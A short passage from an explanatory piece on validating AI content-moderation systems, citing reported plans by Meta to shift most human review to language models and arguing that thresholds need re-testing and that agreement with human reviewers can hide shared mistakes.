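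The speed of the change makes those measurements more urgent. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models took over about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, and that Meta wants to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta also told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark. Even if the new model is better, Meta would need to repeat the replay and the silent run before reusing any threshold it had set for Gemini. The models also learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so comparing their decisions with those of reviewers may not reveal mistakes that both make.
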